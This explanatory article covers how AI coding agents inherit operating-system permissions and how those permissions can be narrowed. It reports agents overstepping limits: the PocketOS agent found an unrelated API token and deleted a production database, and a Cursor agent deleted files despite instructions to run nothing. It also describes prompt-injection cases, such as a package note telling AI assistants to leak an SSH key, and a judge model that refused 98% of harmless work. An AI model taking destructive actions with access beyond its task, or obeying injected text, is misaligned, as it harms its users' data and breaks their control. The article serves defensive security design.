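# How AI agents inherit operating system permissions, and how those permissions can be narrowed

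## How operating systems attach permissions to programs

An operating system runs a computer's other programs and controls which files, devices and network connections each of them can use. It does this through permissions attached to something fairly stable, such as a person's account, an installed app or a website. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running commands or clicking, to complete a task. On a personal computer, an agent usually runs inside another program, such as a terminal, code editor or browser, and uses the permissions that program and its user already have. These tend to be much broader than the task needs, because people granted them earlier, for other purposes.

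### The permission check

When somebody starts a program, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory, open files and network connections. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) traces processes back to time-sharing computers, where many programs used one machine, and describes how the isolation between processes, at first mainly a convenience, became a security mechanism. Two programs started by the same script cannot read each other's memory, but they can open the same files on disk, and files matter more than memory for agents.

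A process can start other processes, called its children, and these can start their own. All the descendants of a process form its process tree. If a developer opens a terminal (a window for typing commands), starts a coding agent there, and the agent runs a test command, the agent and the test both belong to the terminal's process tree.

Every process has an identity. On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, this is mainly the number of a user account, plus the groups the account belongs to. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks that identity when a process tries to use something. Howells's *Credentials in Linux* divides the check into a subject (usually the process that acts), an object (the file, network socket or other process it acts on), an action (such as read, write or delete) and the rules that allow or deny the combination. For a traditional Unix file, the rules state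 separately whether the file's owner, members of its group and everybody else may read, write or execute it.

Suppose a file belongs to account 501 and only its owner may read it. When a process running under account 501 tries to read the file, the kernel compares the two account numbers, finds that they match, and opens it. The kernel does not check the program's name or the reason for the request. Linux also supports system-wide rules through modules such as SELinux, which label processes and files. These modules can treat two programs under one account differently, but someone must first write a policy for the program.

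The classic picture of a permission check comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes a wall around each object, with a door and a guard. They wanted the guard to check every access, and noted that this requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from. Unix identifies the account behind a request quite reliably, but doesn't record what task the request is for.

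### Permission units compared

A grant is a permission given by a user or administrator, and the permission unit is whatever receives it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this unit a "principal". Systems differ considerably in the unit they use.

| Permission unit | How the system recognises it | What shares its permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Unix user | User and group numbers on each process | Ordinarily, every program the person runs |
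| Mobile app (Android) | A separate user number for each app | All the code inside that app |
| macOS app | The app that macOS holds responsible for a request | The app, and usually its helpers and the commands that run in it |
| Windows account | Account and group identifiers in a token on each process | Programs the person runs, except those that start with a reduced token |
| Website in a browser | Its origin: scheme (such as https), host name and port | All active pages and scripts from that origin |

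Attaching permissions to user accounts protects people who share a machine from one another, but it doesn't protect a person from the programs they run. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as the main difference between Android and older systems. It notes that malicious code on a desktop or server often doesn't need to break through any security boundary, because the user's full permissions are enough. Ransomware, for example, can encrypt a person's documents because the account already has permission to rewrite them. Android kept the Unix check but uses it to separate apps instead of people. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, each app receives its own user number and runs in its own process.

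macOS uses two units at once. File permissions belong to the account, and a second system, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), adds grants for each app. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* names Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes as places where an app needs the user's consent. A request has to pass both checks. Even Full Disk Access, the TCC grant that opens nearly all of a user's data to an app, cannot override file permissions, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* explains. For a protected folder, then, a process can do only what the account's permissions and the app's grants both allow.

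Browser designers chose to group web addresses into origins rather than treat each address separately. Separate treatment would require explicit consent before content from one address could interact with content from another. Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, calls this cumbersome for developers, since a web application usually consists of many resources that work together. A drawback of grouping is that if a university hosts all its students' pages under one host name, every student's site falls within the same origin. Barth also warns against withholding a privilege from one page while granting it to another in the same origin. The browser does not isolate the two, so the page without the privilege can usually get it through the page that has it.

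That warning also applies to agents. Denying a file only to the agent helps little if the agent can start, or send commands to, another program under the same account that is allowed to read the file.

### Least privilege and excess authority

Least privilege, one of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation means that part of a design deserves a careful look.

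A little set notation makes the idea exact. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, represent a permission as a pair of an operation and a resource, for example "read" and a particular file. Let P(u) be the set of such pairs open to permission unit u, and let N(t) be the set that task t needs. Then

excess authority = P(u) − N(t),

that is, everything the unit may do that the task does not call for. The opposite difference, N(t) − P(u), is the shortfall. If it contains anything, the task fails or somebody has to grant more. Under perfect least privilege both differences are empty.

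Excess authority builds up even when the user has a good reason for every grant. Suppose one unit has to serve tasks t₁ to tₙ and the user does not want to be interrupted at the start of each. P(u) must then contain everything in N(t₁) through N(tₙ). While t₁ runs, any permission that only the other tasks need is excess. The excess grows as the tasks become more varied.

Two figures cited by Parkinson and colleagues suggest that working systems normally grant far more permissions than programs need, and did so before agents arrived. A vendor's analysis of cloud systems found that identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to software projects) found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Neither figure concerns agents on desktop computers. The first also measures use rather than need, and a permission for restoring backups may go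 unused for years and still be necessary.

How much an agent can access is a poor guide to the danger, because one private key can matter more than ten thousand cached images. Parkinson and colleagues single out agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination that is dangerous even though each ability might be harmless alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses risks that arise only when an agent chains them together.

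*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations tolerated excess permissions because nobody could issue a person with new ones for every task, so companies settled for permissions by role. An accountant receives the permissions that accountants generally need. This works tolerably well when the accountant has judgement and the accountant's software does roughly the same thing every day.

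### Why agents strain these units

A conventional app has a fairly fixed purpose, because its developers decided in advance what it would do with a file or a web page. Bugs and malicious updates can change its behaviour, but a mail program does not normally start reorganising a photo library because of a sentence in a message. A user who knows which app it is therefore knows roughly what access it needs.

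An agent's needs depend on what the user asks for and on what the agent finds as it works. Pirch and colleagues describe the usual loop. The agent's software gives the model a list of messages that includes the user's request, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the list, which the model then reads to pick the next action. Any file, web page or error message that the agent reads therefore helps determine its next step.

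A prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an AI model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The writer of the text doesn't need an account on the machine and only has to put the text where the agent will read it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a coding agent, the user's request, the contents of files and the output of tools all reach one model that cannot tell them apart, and by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Pirch and colleagues doubt that anyone will make models resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system should stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing message.

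Parkinson and colleagues give an example of the harm excess authority can do. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, a site that stores software projects in repositories, with an older type of access token that covers every repository its user can reach. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. If the user only wants a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two tools that can read that repository. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented this. But that token would be too narrow if the user next wanted to repair a failing build, which means writing code, or to work in a different repository.

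Agents can cause trouble even without an attacker. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases when a weaker one would have worked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege matters more for agents but is also harder to apply to them. Agents are useful because they can adapt how they carry out a job, and this flexibility encourages developers to hand out broad tools and credentials from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to fit permissions to the current task instead of a lasting agent identity, and asks deployers to avoid giving agents excessive access to the host machine.

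Removing an agent's excess authority does not stop it from misusing the authority its task requires. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a project can put bad code into it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore treats least privilege as a necessary part of the defence against prompt injection, to be combined with methods that separate instructions from data.

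### A running example: one failing test

A developer on a Mac opens a terminal that has Full Disk Access, starts a coding agent in it, and asks the agent to fix one failing test. The task needs three things:

- to read and write the files in one project folder
- to run the test command
- to download packages from one registry, a server that distributes software libraries

Together these roughly make up N(t). If the fault is in a library in a neighbouring folder, N(t) grows partway through the job.

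P(u) is far larger because the same account can reach data unrelated to the test. This data includes the developer's mail, an SSH key (a file that logs the developer in to other machines), a browser profile (the folder where a browser keeps its history and login sessions), and the credentials that command-line tools use to manage the company's cloud servers.

A command-line tool has no window in which to ask for consent, so macOS checks the permissions of the app that started it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) gives this as the reason many people prefer to grant Terminal Full Disk Access. Revoking that access would protect the mail, but SSH keys and cloud credentials usually sit in hidden folders in the user's home folder, outside the locations that TCC protects, where only the account's file permissions control access. Access to the browser profile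 depends on the browser and the version of macOS. In macOS 27, according to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Firefox's profile folder became inaccessible from Terminal, while a password manager's folder beside it stayed accessible. The example assumes a browser whose profile the terminal can still read.

Suppose that one of the packages the agent downloads includes a note telling AI assistants to copy the developer's SSH key into a bug report. The model may well ignore the note. If it complies, the agent's process tries to read the key file, and the kernel runs its usual permission check. The process runs under the developer's account, which owns the file and has permission to read it, so the kernel opens the file just as it would if the developer had typed the command.

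## What an agent inherits from the terminal that starts it

The agent in the last example automatically inherited the developer's account from the shell, the program that reads and runs commands in a terminal window. Every program the agent starts inherits the account in the same way. A program can also inherit passwords and open connections from the program that starts it.

### From the shell to the test command

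Unix systems usually start a program in two steps. A process copies itself with a system call named fork, and the copy, called the child, then loads a different program with another named exec. When the developer types the agent's name, the shell forks and the child becomes the agent. When the agent runs the failing test, its process forks too, and that child becomes the test runner. Some programs use a single call that combines the two steps, normally with the same result for permissions. The manual pages cited here are for Linux, but macOS works similarly on these points.

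According to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the child is an exact duplicate of its parent apart from a list of exceptions. Most are bookkeeping. For instance, the child has its own process number and doesn't inherit its parent's timers. The only exception that looks much like a permission is that the child doesn't inherit direct access to hardware ports, which ordinary accounts don't have anyway.

In the second step, the existing process keeps its process ID and most of its attributes, while the new program's code and data replace the old program's in memory. Linux man-pages' *execve* calls the common description of this step, "executing a new process", misleading because no new process is created.

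| | At fork | At exec | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and group numbers | The child gets copies | The process keeps them, unless the program file has a special mark | The test runs under the developer's account |
| Environment variables | The child gets a copy | The caller supplies a list, usually its own | A cloud password set in the shell reaches the test |
| Open files and connections | The child gets references to the same ones | They stay open, except those marked to close | The test can write to the developer's terminal window |
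| Working directory | The child starts in its parent's | No change | The test starts in the project folder |
| Memory | The child gets a copy | The new program overwrites it | None of the agent's code remains in the test's process |

The special mark in the first row is set-user-ID (or set-group-ID for groups). A program file with this mark runs with the permissions of the file's owner instead of those of the person who started it. The sudo command, which lets a user run something as the administrator, relies on it. A child process can therefore have more permissions than its parent. It has fewer only if a program gave some up or someone restricted the process tree. Child processes inherit kernel restrictions just as they inherit the account.

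According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the kernel checks the user number not only for file access but also when one process sends a signal to another, for example to stop it. A badly written test can therefore shut down the developer's editor, because both run under the same user number.

Environment variables are pieces of "name=value" text that a process passes to its children. Many are harmless settings, such as the user's preferred language, but developers often keep passwords and access keys in them because command-line tools read them from there. According to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, the shell gets some of its variables from startup scripts. If a developer added a cloud key to such a script two years ago, every terminal opened since then has had the key, and so has every agent started from one. Each child gets its own copy, so deleting the variable in the shell doesn't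 remove it from an agent that is already running.

Programs usually pass all their environment variables to the programs they start, but the kernel doesn't require this. The caller gives exec the list of variables as an argument and can pass a shorter one. The example code in the *execve* manual starts a program with an empty environment. An agent could likewise start the test runner with only the variables the test needs, but its developers would have to know which those are, and many tests fail without a database password or some other setting that nobody has written down.

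Linux man-pages' *chdir(2)* describes a process's working directory as the starting point for interpreting file names that don't give a full path. By giving a full path, the process can open any file its account can open, including files outside the working directory. Users may mistake the directory for a boundary because they start a coding agent in a project folder and expect it to work there.

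A process uses numbers called file descriptors to refer to the files and connections it has open. The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, so a child that inherits the descriptor can read from the file or write to it without another check. In a plain terminal, the inherited descriptors are usually just the keyboard and the screen. They matter more when the parent is a larger program that has, for example, an open database connection. Descriptors stay open through exec by default, so the parent has to mark the ones that should close. Several programming languages now do this automatically.

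### The same command on Windows

Windows doesn't copy a process in order to start another, but the child ends up with much the same powers. When a user logs on, Windows checks the password and produces an access token, an object that holds the identity and privileges of the user's account. Microsoft's *Access tokens* states that every process run for this user has a copy of it. Windows then consults the token whenever the process tries to use a protected object, as the Unix kernel consults the user number. (This token stays inside the operating system. The access tokens that websites and cloud companies issue are strings of characters that anyone can copy.)

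A new process normally gets its token from its parent. O'Reilly's *What Is a Token?* describes a case where this surprises programmers. A thread in a Windows program (one of the sequences of instructions it runs in parallel) can temporarily act as a different user, which Windows calls impersonation. If that thread starts a new process, the child still gets the parent process's token, not the impersonated user's. A background service that impersonates an ordinary user and then starts an agent in the simplest way would therefore run the agent with the service's own permissions, which may be far greater than the user's.

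According to Microsoft's *Inheritance*, a child process can also receive environment variables, the current directory, the console, and open handles, which are the Windows counterpart of file descriptors. The parent must choose to pass on handles when it starts the child. A secure-coding standard from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University illustrates the danger of inheritance with a program that opens Notepad. The program runs Notepad with its own privileges and passes on its handles, so an attacker who exploits Notepad can use both.

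On Windows, programmers can keep a child process from inheriting all of its parent's permissions. A Windows function makes a restricted version of an access token, with some privileges deleted and some group memberships disabled, and the parent can start the child with that version. Somebody has to decide what to remove, and a program that starts a child in the ordinary way removes nothing.

### Account permissions, secrets and live connections

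What the agent inherits falls into three groups, and a measure that removes one can leave the others untouched.

The agent gets the account's file permissions along with its user number or Windows token. It can open every file the account can, including files created after the agent starts. An agent run by an administrator is therefore a much bigger risk than one run by a guest. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a defence contractor who connected a personal coding agent with administrative credentials to an unclassified Pentagon network. The agent ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

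The operating system controls who can read a file containing a secret, such as a cloud key, but the cloud company controls what the key can do. Once a program has read the key, it can use the key from any computer. Only the issuer can cancel the key; stopping the program doesn't. Clearing the environment variables removes the secrets stored in them, but the agent can still read secrets in any files it has access to.

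A live connection lets a program use a secret without reading it. The usual example is the SSH agent, a background program unrelated to AI despite its name. It keeps the developer's private keys in memory and signs login requests for other programs, which reach it through a socket, a connection point that appears as a file. The shell normally holds the socket's location in an environment variable. The coding agent inherits this variable, and its account has permission to open the socket, so it can request signatures just as the developer's own tools do. The keys never leave the SSH agent, so they can't be copied through the socket. But while the SSH agent is running and unlocked, any program that can reach the socket can usually log in to every server that accepts one of the keys.

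If the developer in the running example makes the SSH key file unreadable after the SSH agent has loaded the key, the coding agent can still log in with it. Even if the developer also stops the SSH agent, the company's servers are still exposed if the cloud key remains in the startup script.

### Why the log names the developer

Logs can record only the information about a request that is available to the computer doing the logging. When a process opens a file, the kernel has the user number, the process number and the name of the program. If file logging is on and the test runner reads a key, the log entry will give the developer's account and the test runner's name. The entry would look the same if the developer had run the test by hand.

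Reading a secret from an environment variable leaves even less of a record, because the variable is already in the process's memory and reading it requires no request to the kernel that could be logged. The only record comes when a program uses the secret and the company that issued it logs the use under the customer's name. When a program logs in through an SSH agent, the remote server records a successful login with the developer's key.

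Investigators can sometimes trace the test runner back to the coding agent, because each Unix process also carries the ID of the process that created it, and this ID survives exec. To do so, they need a complete record of which process started which, so recording must have been on beforehand. The method works only within the machine, because a cloud company receives the key but not the process tree.

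### Rules in the agent's own code

Many coding agents have rules of their own, such as a list of folders they must not read. Some of these rules are only instructions to the model, which it may fail to follow. Others are checks that the agent's software runs before carrying out an action the model has chosen. These checks are more reliable because the software can block the action.

But such a check covers only what passes through the agent's software. For example, an agent's file-reading tool might block the folder with the SSH keys, while the agent's rules allow the model to run the project's tests. To run them, the agent forks, and exec replaces the child's copy of the agent's code, including the check, with the test runner. If one of the tests opens the key file, the request goes straight to the kernel, which allows it because the process runs under the developer's account number.

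Checking a command more carefully helps only a little, because its text rarely shows what the program will do. A command to run the tests executes whatever code is in the test files, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. Hegelich and colleagues argue that many failures of coding agents happen below the level at which the agent's software handles its tools. They want the checks placed where the operating system resolves file names, starts processes and opens network connections.

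Their own trial gives some support to this. It compared several defences on 252 test cases, a little under half of them harmless programming work. A text filter that looked for forbidden patterns stopped 44% of the attacks. A small language model used as a judge stopped all of them, but it also refused 98% of the harmless work. Fixed checks placed closer to the operating system stopped 94% and refused no harmless work. The exact figures are weak evidence, because the researchers designed both the winning system and the test cases, and a larger model would probably have refused less harmless work. The weakness of text filters is easier to believe, since the same action can be written in many ways.

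Agent software can also fail to enforce its rules on the agent. Crane, the founder of PocketOS (the company in the case below), cites an example from Cursor, an AI code editor with a planning mode that is supposed to keep its agent from changing anything. In December 2025, a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a bug after the agent deleted files and stopped processes even though the user had told it to run nothing.

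### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The fullest account is Crane's post from the following day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. It encountered a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. To do this it looked for an API token, a string that authorises requests to a company's servers, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing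 web domains. The agent used a standard command-line program to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held production data, and the backups stored with it were deleted too, all in nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent that Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

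Crane's explanation of why the agent deleted a production volume comes largely from the agent, which, when Crane asked, listed the rules it had broken. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* rightly calls this not wholly reliable, since a model's later explanation of its behaviour is more generated text and may not match the actual cause. The facts about permissions are better supported. Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume.

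The operating system played a small part in this. The agent could read the file containing the token, start the command-line program and connect to the internet because the account it ran under could. None of this gave it any power over the database, which was on Railway's computers, where PocketOS's user accounts and file permissions don't apply.

That power came from the token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that "every token is effectively root", root being the all-powerful administrator account on Unix. Abdelwahab disagrees. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and project tokens could be narrowed to a single environment. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. *Empty Pockets*, in The Daily WTF, reports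 that its writer, who had never used Railway, tried creating a project token and saw no option to limit it.

Both sides may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, but he doesn't describe one that permits domain changes and forbids deletions. Railway does offer finer permissions to outside apps that act for a user, through a separate system. A token confined to the staging environment would have stopped the agent. But if the domains belonged to the production service, the narrowest suitable token would have covered production and probably would have let the agent delete the volume too.

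Limits on the agent's own machine might have helped, depending on details that Crane doesn't give. Restricting the agent to the project folder would have kept it from the token only if the file was stored elsewhere, which is unclear from the description "unrelated to the task". Blocking network access to Railway would have prevented the deletion, but the agent may have needed Railway for its job. The written rules didn't prevent it. The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but the deletion was a web request.

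The design of Railway's service was a third reason the loss happened so quickly. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, a program that offers an agent a fixed set of tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk. This is an improvement over a permanent token in a file if the developer also deletes the file and cancels the token. Otherwise the agent can still find the old token and send requests directly, as one did at PocketOS.

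## How macOS assigns an agent's access to the app that launched it

Child processes inherit an account number, but their TCC access depends on which app macOS treats as responsible for them. TCC stores its grants in a database, listed by app. When a program requests protected data, macOS identifies the responsible app and looks up its grants. For an agent started in a terminal, that app is normally the terminal. By giving Full Disk Access to Terminal, the developer in the running example also gave it to the coding agent, the test command and anything the test starts.

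### From request to decision

Suppose Terminal doesn't have Full Disk Access, and the agent runs a command that lists the files in the developer's Documents folder. Going by The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy*, which covers macOS 26.4, the check runs roughly like this:

1. The command asks to list the folder, and macOS passes the request to a background service called sandboxd.
2. sandboxd asks TCC whether to allow it.
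3. TCC follows the attribution chain, the line of programs that led to the request, until it reaches an app with a graphical interface. Here the chain goes from the command to the agent, then to the shell, then to Terminal. Terminal is the responsible process.
4. TCC looks in its database for a decision about Terminal and this folder. It also checks Terminal's code signature, which identifies the app and its developer.
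5. If TCC finds a decision, it applies it. If not, macOS shows a dialog that names Terminal, and TCC stores the user's answer as Terminal's.

macOS shows the dialog only for some kinds of data. Others, such as the mail database, require Full Disk Access, which the user must turn on in System Settings. The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* (2018) reproduces the system log for a command that tried to list the calendar folder in an older version of macOS. The log recorded the command as the requester, Terminal as the responsible app and Full Disk Access as the required permission.

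It is hard to find out exactly what TCC protects. The Eclectic Light Company looked for a complete official list of protected folders and couldn't find one. According to *tcc and the platform sandbox policy*, macOS considers the class of storage a file belongs to and attributes of the process requesting access, as well as the file's path. For example, it recognises the Downloads folder by its path, but an app's own program files by their type.

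TCC may also protect less than users expect. The Eclectic Light Company wrote a small test app and found that the folder controls applied only to listing a folder or opening a file in it. The app could save files in a protected folder without any grant if the account's file permissions allowed it. An earlier explainer from the same company described a prompt before saving as well, which conflicts with this result. If the newer finding is right, refusing Terminal access to Documents stops an agent from reading the files there but not from adding new ones.

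When a user picks a file in an app's Open window, macOS treats the choice as permission and shows no dialog. This rarely helps a command-line agent, which opens files by name.

### A calendar request that appears to come from iTerm

An experiment in Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* shows the effect of this design. A developer at Qt, which makes tools for building desktop programs, wrote a tiny program that only tried to open the folder holding the user's calendars. When the developer opened it from Finder, the Mac's file manager, macOS asked whether to give the test program access to the calendars. The developer then started the same program by typing its path in iTerm, an alternative to Apple's Terminal, and macOS asked whether to give iTerm access instead.

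A system command for inspecting processes confirmed that macOS held iTerm responsible. The developer could also get the first result from the command line, with a command that opens an app the way Finder does. A complete Mac app that an agent opens this way therefore doesn't get the terminal's permissions, because macOS treats the app as responsible for itself. But coding agents mostly run plain command-line tools, which they start directly.

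Tracing requests to a parent app makes sense for apps with helper programs. The Eclectic Light Company gives the example of an app that indexes the user's files using a separate command-line tool. The user may not know the tool exists, so a dialog naming it would be harder to answer than one naming the app. The same developer wrote both programs for the same purpose, so a user who trusts the app with the Documents folder can probably trust the tool with it too.

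A terminal doesn't have this relationship with the programs it runs, because its developers didn't write them and can't predict what they will do. If a dialog asks whether Terminal may read Documents while an agent is working, the user can't tell from the name whether the request came from the agent, the test or an installation script in a package the agent just downloaded. The user's answer applies to all of them, and to a different agent run from Terminal next month.

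The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving Terminal with Full Disk Access for longer than necessary, since one flawed or malicious tool could use that access. It gives the example of criminals persuading people to paste harmful commands into Terminal. An agent writes and runs commands itself, so a harmful command can run without the user pasting it.

Programs outside the terminal can also use its access. *Terminal and Full Disk Access* (Tsai, 2022) quotes a post by the developer Jeff Johnson, who pointed out that other apps can have Terminal run a script for them with Terminal's permissions. Giving Terminal Full Disk Access therefore gave it, in effect, to every app on the Mac that didn't run in a sandbox (an externally enforced limit on what a program can use). Johnson wasn't urging people to panic and planned to keep the setting on.

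Code editors have the same problem as terminals. When users of Qt's editor, Qt Creator, tested their own programs, macOS treated the editor as responsible for the programs' requests, and some requests failed unless the editor had supplied a reason. Qt noticed the problem because Qt Creator was accumulating written explanations of why it needed the user's contacts, calendars and photos, none of which the editor itself needed. Qt found that the editors CLion and Visual Studio Code also became responsible for the programs they launched.

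Qt's developer found a remedy in the source code of LLDB, an open-source debugging tool. A program can set a flag when it starts a child, and macOS then treats the child as responsible for its own permission requests. Qt Creator adopted this approach. An app that launches other people's programs, including agents, can therefore give up responsibility for them, though programs that relied on the app's permissions might then need their own.

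Separating the agent from the terminal doesn't always give macOS a suitable app to hold responsible. Some agents are scripts, which are text files of instructions carried out by an interpreter, a general program such as Python. An Apple support engineer, also quoted by Tsai, explained that macOS can't distinguish what a script does from what its interpreter does. A permission granted to the interpreter would therefore cover every other script it runs. The engineer recommended packaging the script as its own program, which is easy for some scripting languages and difficult for others.

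### When a child does not get its parent's grants

Programs also don't always inherit permissions from the app that launched them. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a company described an app that launched a separate Python program to monitor the user's activity. The user had given the main app permission to record the screen, monitor the keyboard and mouse, and use the Mac's accessibility features, but the Python program didn't get any of these permissions.

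Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, replied that macOS generally follows the chain from child to parent, but that the child can break the chain and macOS sometimes doesn't follow it as expected. Quinn then tested a similar arrangement on macOS 15.7.1, using only the permission to monitor the keyboard and mouse, and the child did inherit it from its parent. macOS therefore probably doesn't prevent all child processes from inheriting that permission, but the test doesn't explain the company's failure.

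An earlier case suggests that the way a program starts can affect its access. *macOS 11.4 Breaks Full Disk Access for Helper Tools* (Tsai, 2021) quotes developers who found that, after the update, their background helpers no longer received the main app's Full Disk Access. Other developers, commenting on the post, reported that helpers still received it if the app started them directly as child processes. They suspected that the fault affected only helpers launched in other ways, for example by the macOS service that runs background jobs. If so, an agent that runs on a schedule may have different access from the same agent started by hand in a terminal.

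Sometimes macOS links an agent to the app that launched it, but the user's approval doesn't last. Cursor users can connect the editor's agent to Xcode, Apple's programming environment, through an MCP server. According to the bug report *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"*, macOS kept asking for permission, sometimes several times in a session, even after the user had clicked Allow. The MCP server ran as a child process of one of Cursor's helpers. That helper lacked an entitlement that the main app had (a declaration, built into an app's signature, that it may use a certain system feature). It also used a generic identifier common to many apps built with the same toolkit. Cursor's staff confirmed the missing entitlement in the same thread and said users had no workaround.

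Even Full Disk Access doesn't guarantee access. In May 2026, a user reported in *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, a thread on Apple's discussion site, that Terminal and iTerm both had Full Disk Access but couldn't open folders inside Documents where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had been working. The user suspected that macOS had marked the folders as belonging to the agent's app and was blocking other apps. Others in the thread suspected the agent's own sandbox. Nobody established the cause, and this is only one person's report. The user solved the problem by moving the project out of Documents.

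Apple hasn't published rules that would settle such cases. When another developer asked in *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC* whether macOS checks the launching app or the launched one, Apple's engineer pointed to a general discussion of "responsible code". That discussion deliberately omits how the mechanism works because the mechanism is complex and may change. The list in System Settings is therefore only a rough guide to what an agent can read. To be sure, a user has to start the agent in the usual way and test it on the version of macOS it will run on.

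### Apple's changes of late 2026

On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. In the notice, quoted in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026), Apple explained that this permission largely bypasses the usual privacy controls so that backup apps can work. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding, and it expected the risk to grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. The notice came shortly after a public dispute over how Meta's agent Muse had gained access to a journalist's messages.

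Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple gave no date or details. This worried developers whose apps had nothing to do with backup. Tsai, who makes Mac apps, replied that many apps ask for Full Disk Access only because macOS offers nothing narrower. Tsai's spam filter, for example, needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history. Users also could not see what an app had done with its access. A warning alone would not fix either problem. Someone who installs an agent to search their mail wants it to read some protected data, and Full Disk Access was the only way to allow that.

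The new controls arrived on November 16 in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* describes how they work. When the user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, macOS now usually lets them choose whether to give it access to particular protected folders or the whole disk. If they choose folders, the protections on everything else stay in place. They can change the selection later.

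Granting full disk access takes more effort than choosing folders. According to Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, the default button lets the user choose folders, and the other button is labelled "Bypass System Protections". A user who clicks it has to confirm separately that the app can read, change, delete and export all data, that it can see hidden and recently deleted photos, and that it can browse websites as the user. The user then has to enter a password. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, compares this to initialling each paragraph of a legal document, and thinks it makes the apps look like malware.

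Apple also split a second broad permission, Device Control and Data Access. In macOS 27.2, it was a single switch that let an app send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to a description quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). Version 27.3 replaces the switch with two settings. Accessibility is for assistive software such as screen readers. System & App Protection Override is for automation tools, which probably include most agents that click and type in other apps. With this second setting, the user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages.

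| Setting in macOS 27.3 | What an app can do with the full grant | Narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Read, change, delete and export all the user's files | Only the protected folders the user selects |
| System & App Protection Override | Control the Mac and its apps, see every window and record keystrokes | Only the apps the user selects, with or without asking first |
| Accessibility | Control apps on the user's behalf, as assistive software | None; the user allows it or doesn't |

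The user can choose "Ask First" or "At Any Time" for each app an agent may control. "Ask First" is the closest of these controls to granting access for one task, because the user decides at the time the agent needs it. Apple describes this option only for controlling apps, not for reading folders.

The two settings overlap, so an agent that can't open the mail database may still be able to read mail by controlling the Mail app. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) found that the full version of the override didn't seem to include Full Disk Access, although an app could reach some of the same data through the apps it controlled. Apple warns that an app with the full override can access all the user's data. Limiting an agent's folders therefore achieves little if the user also lets it control every app.

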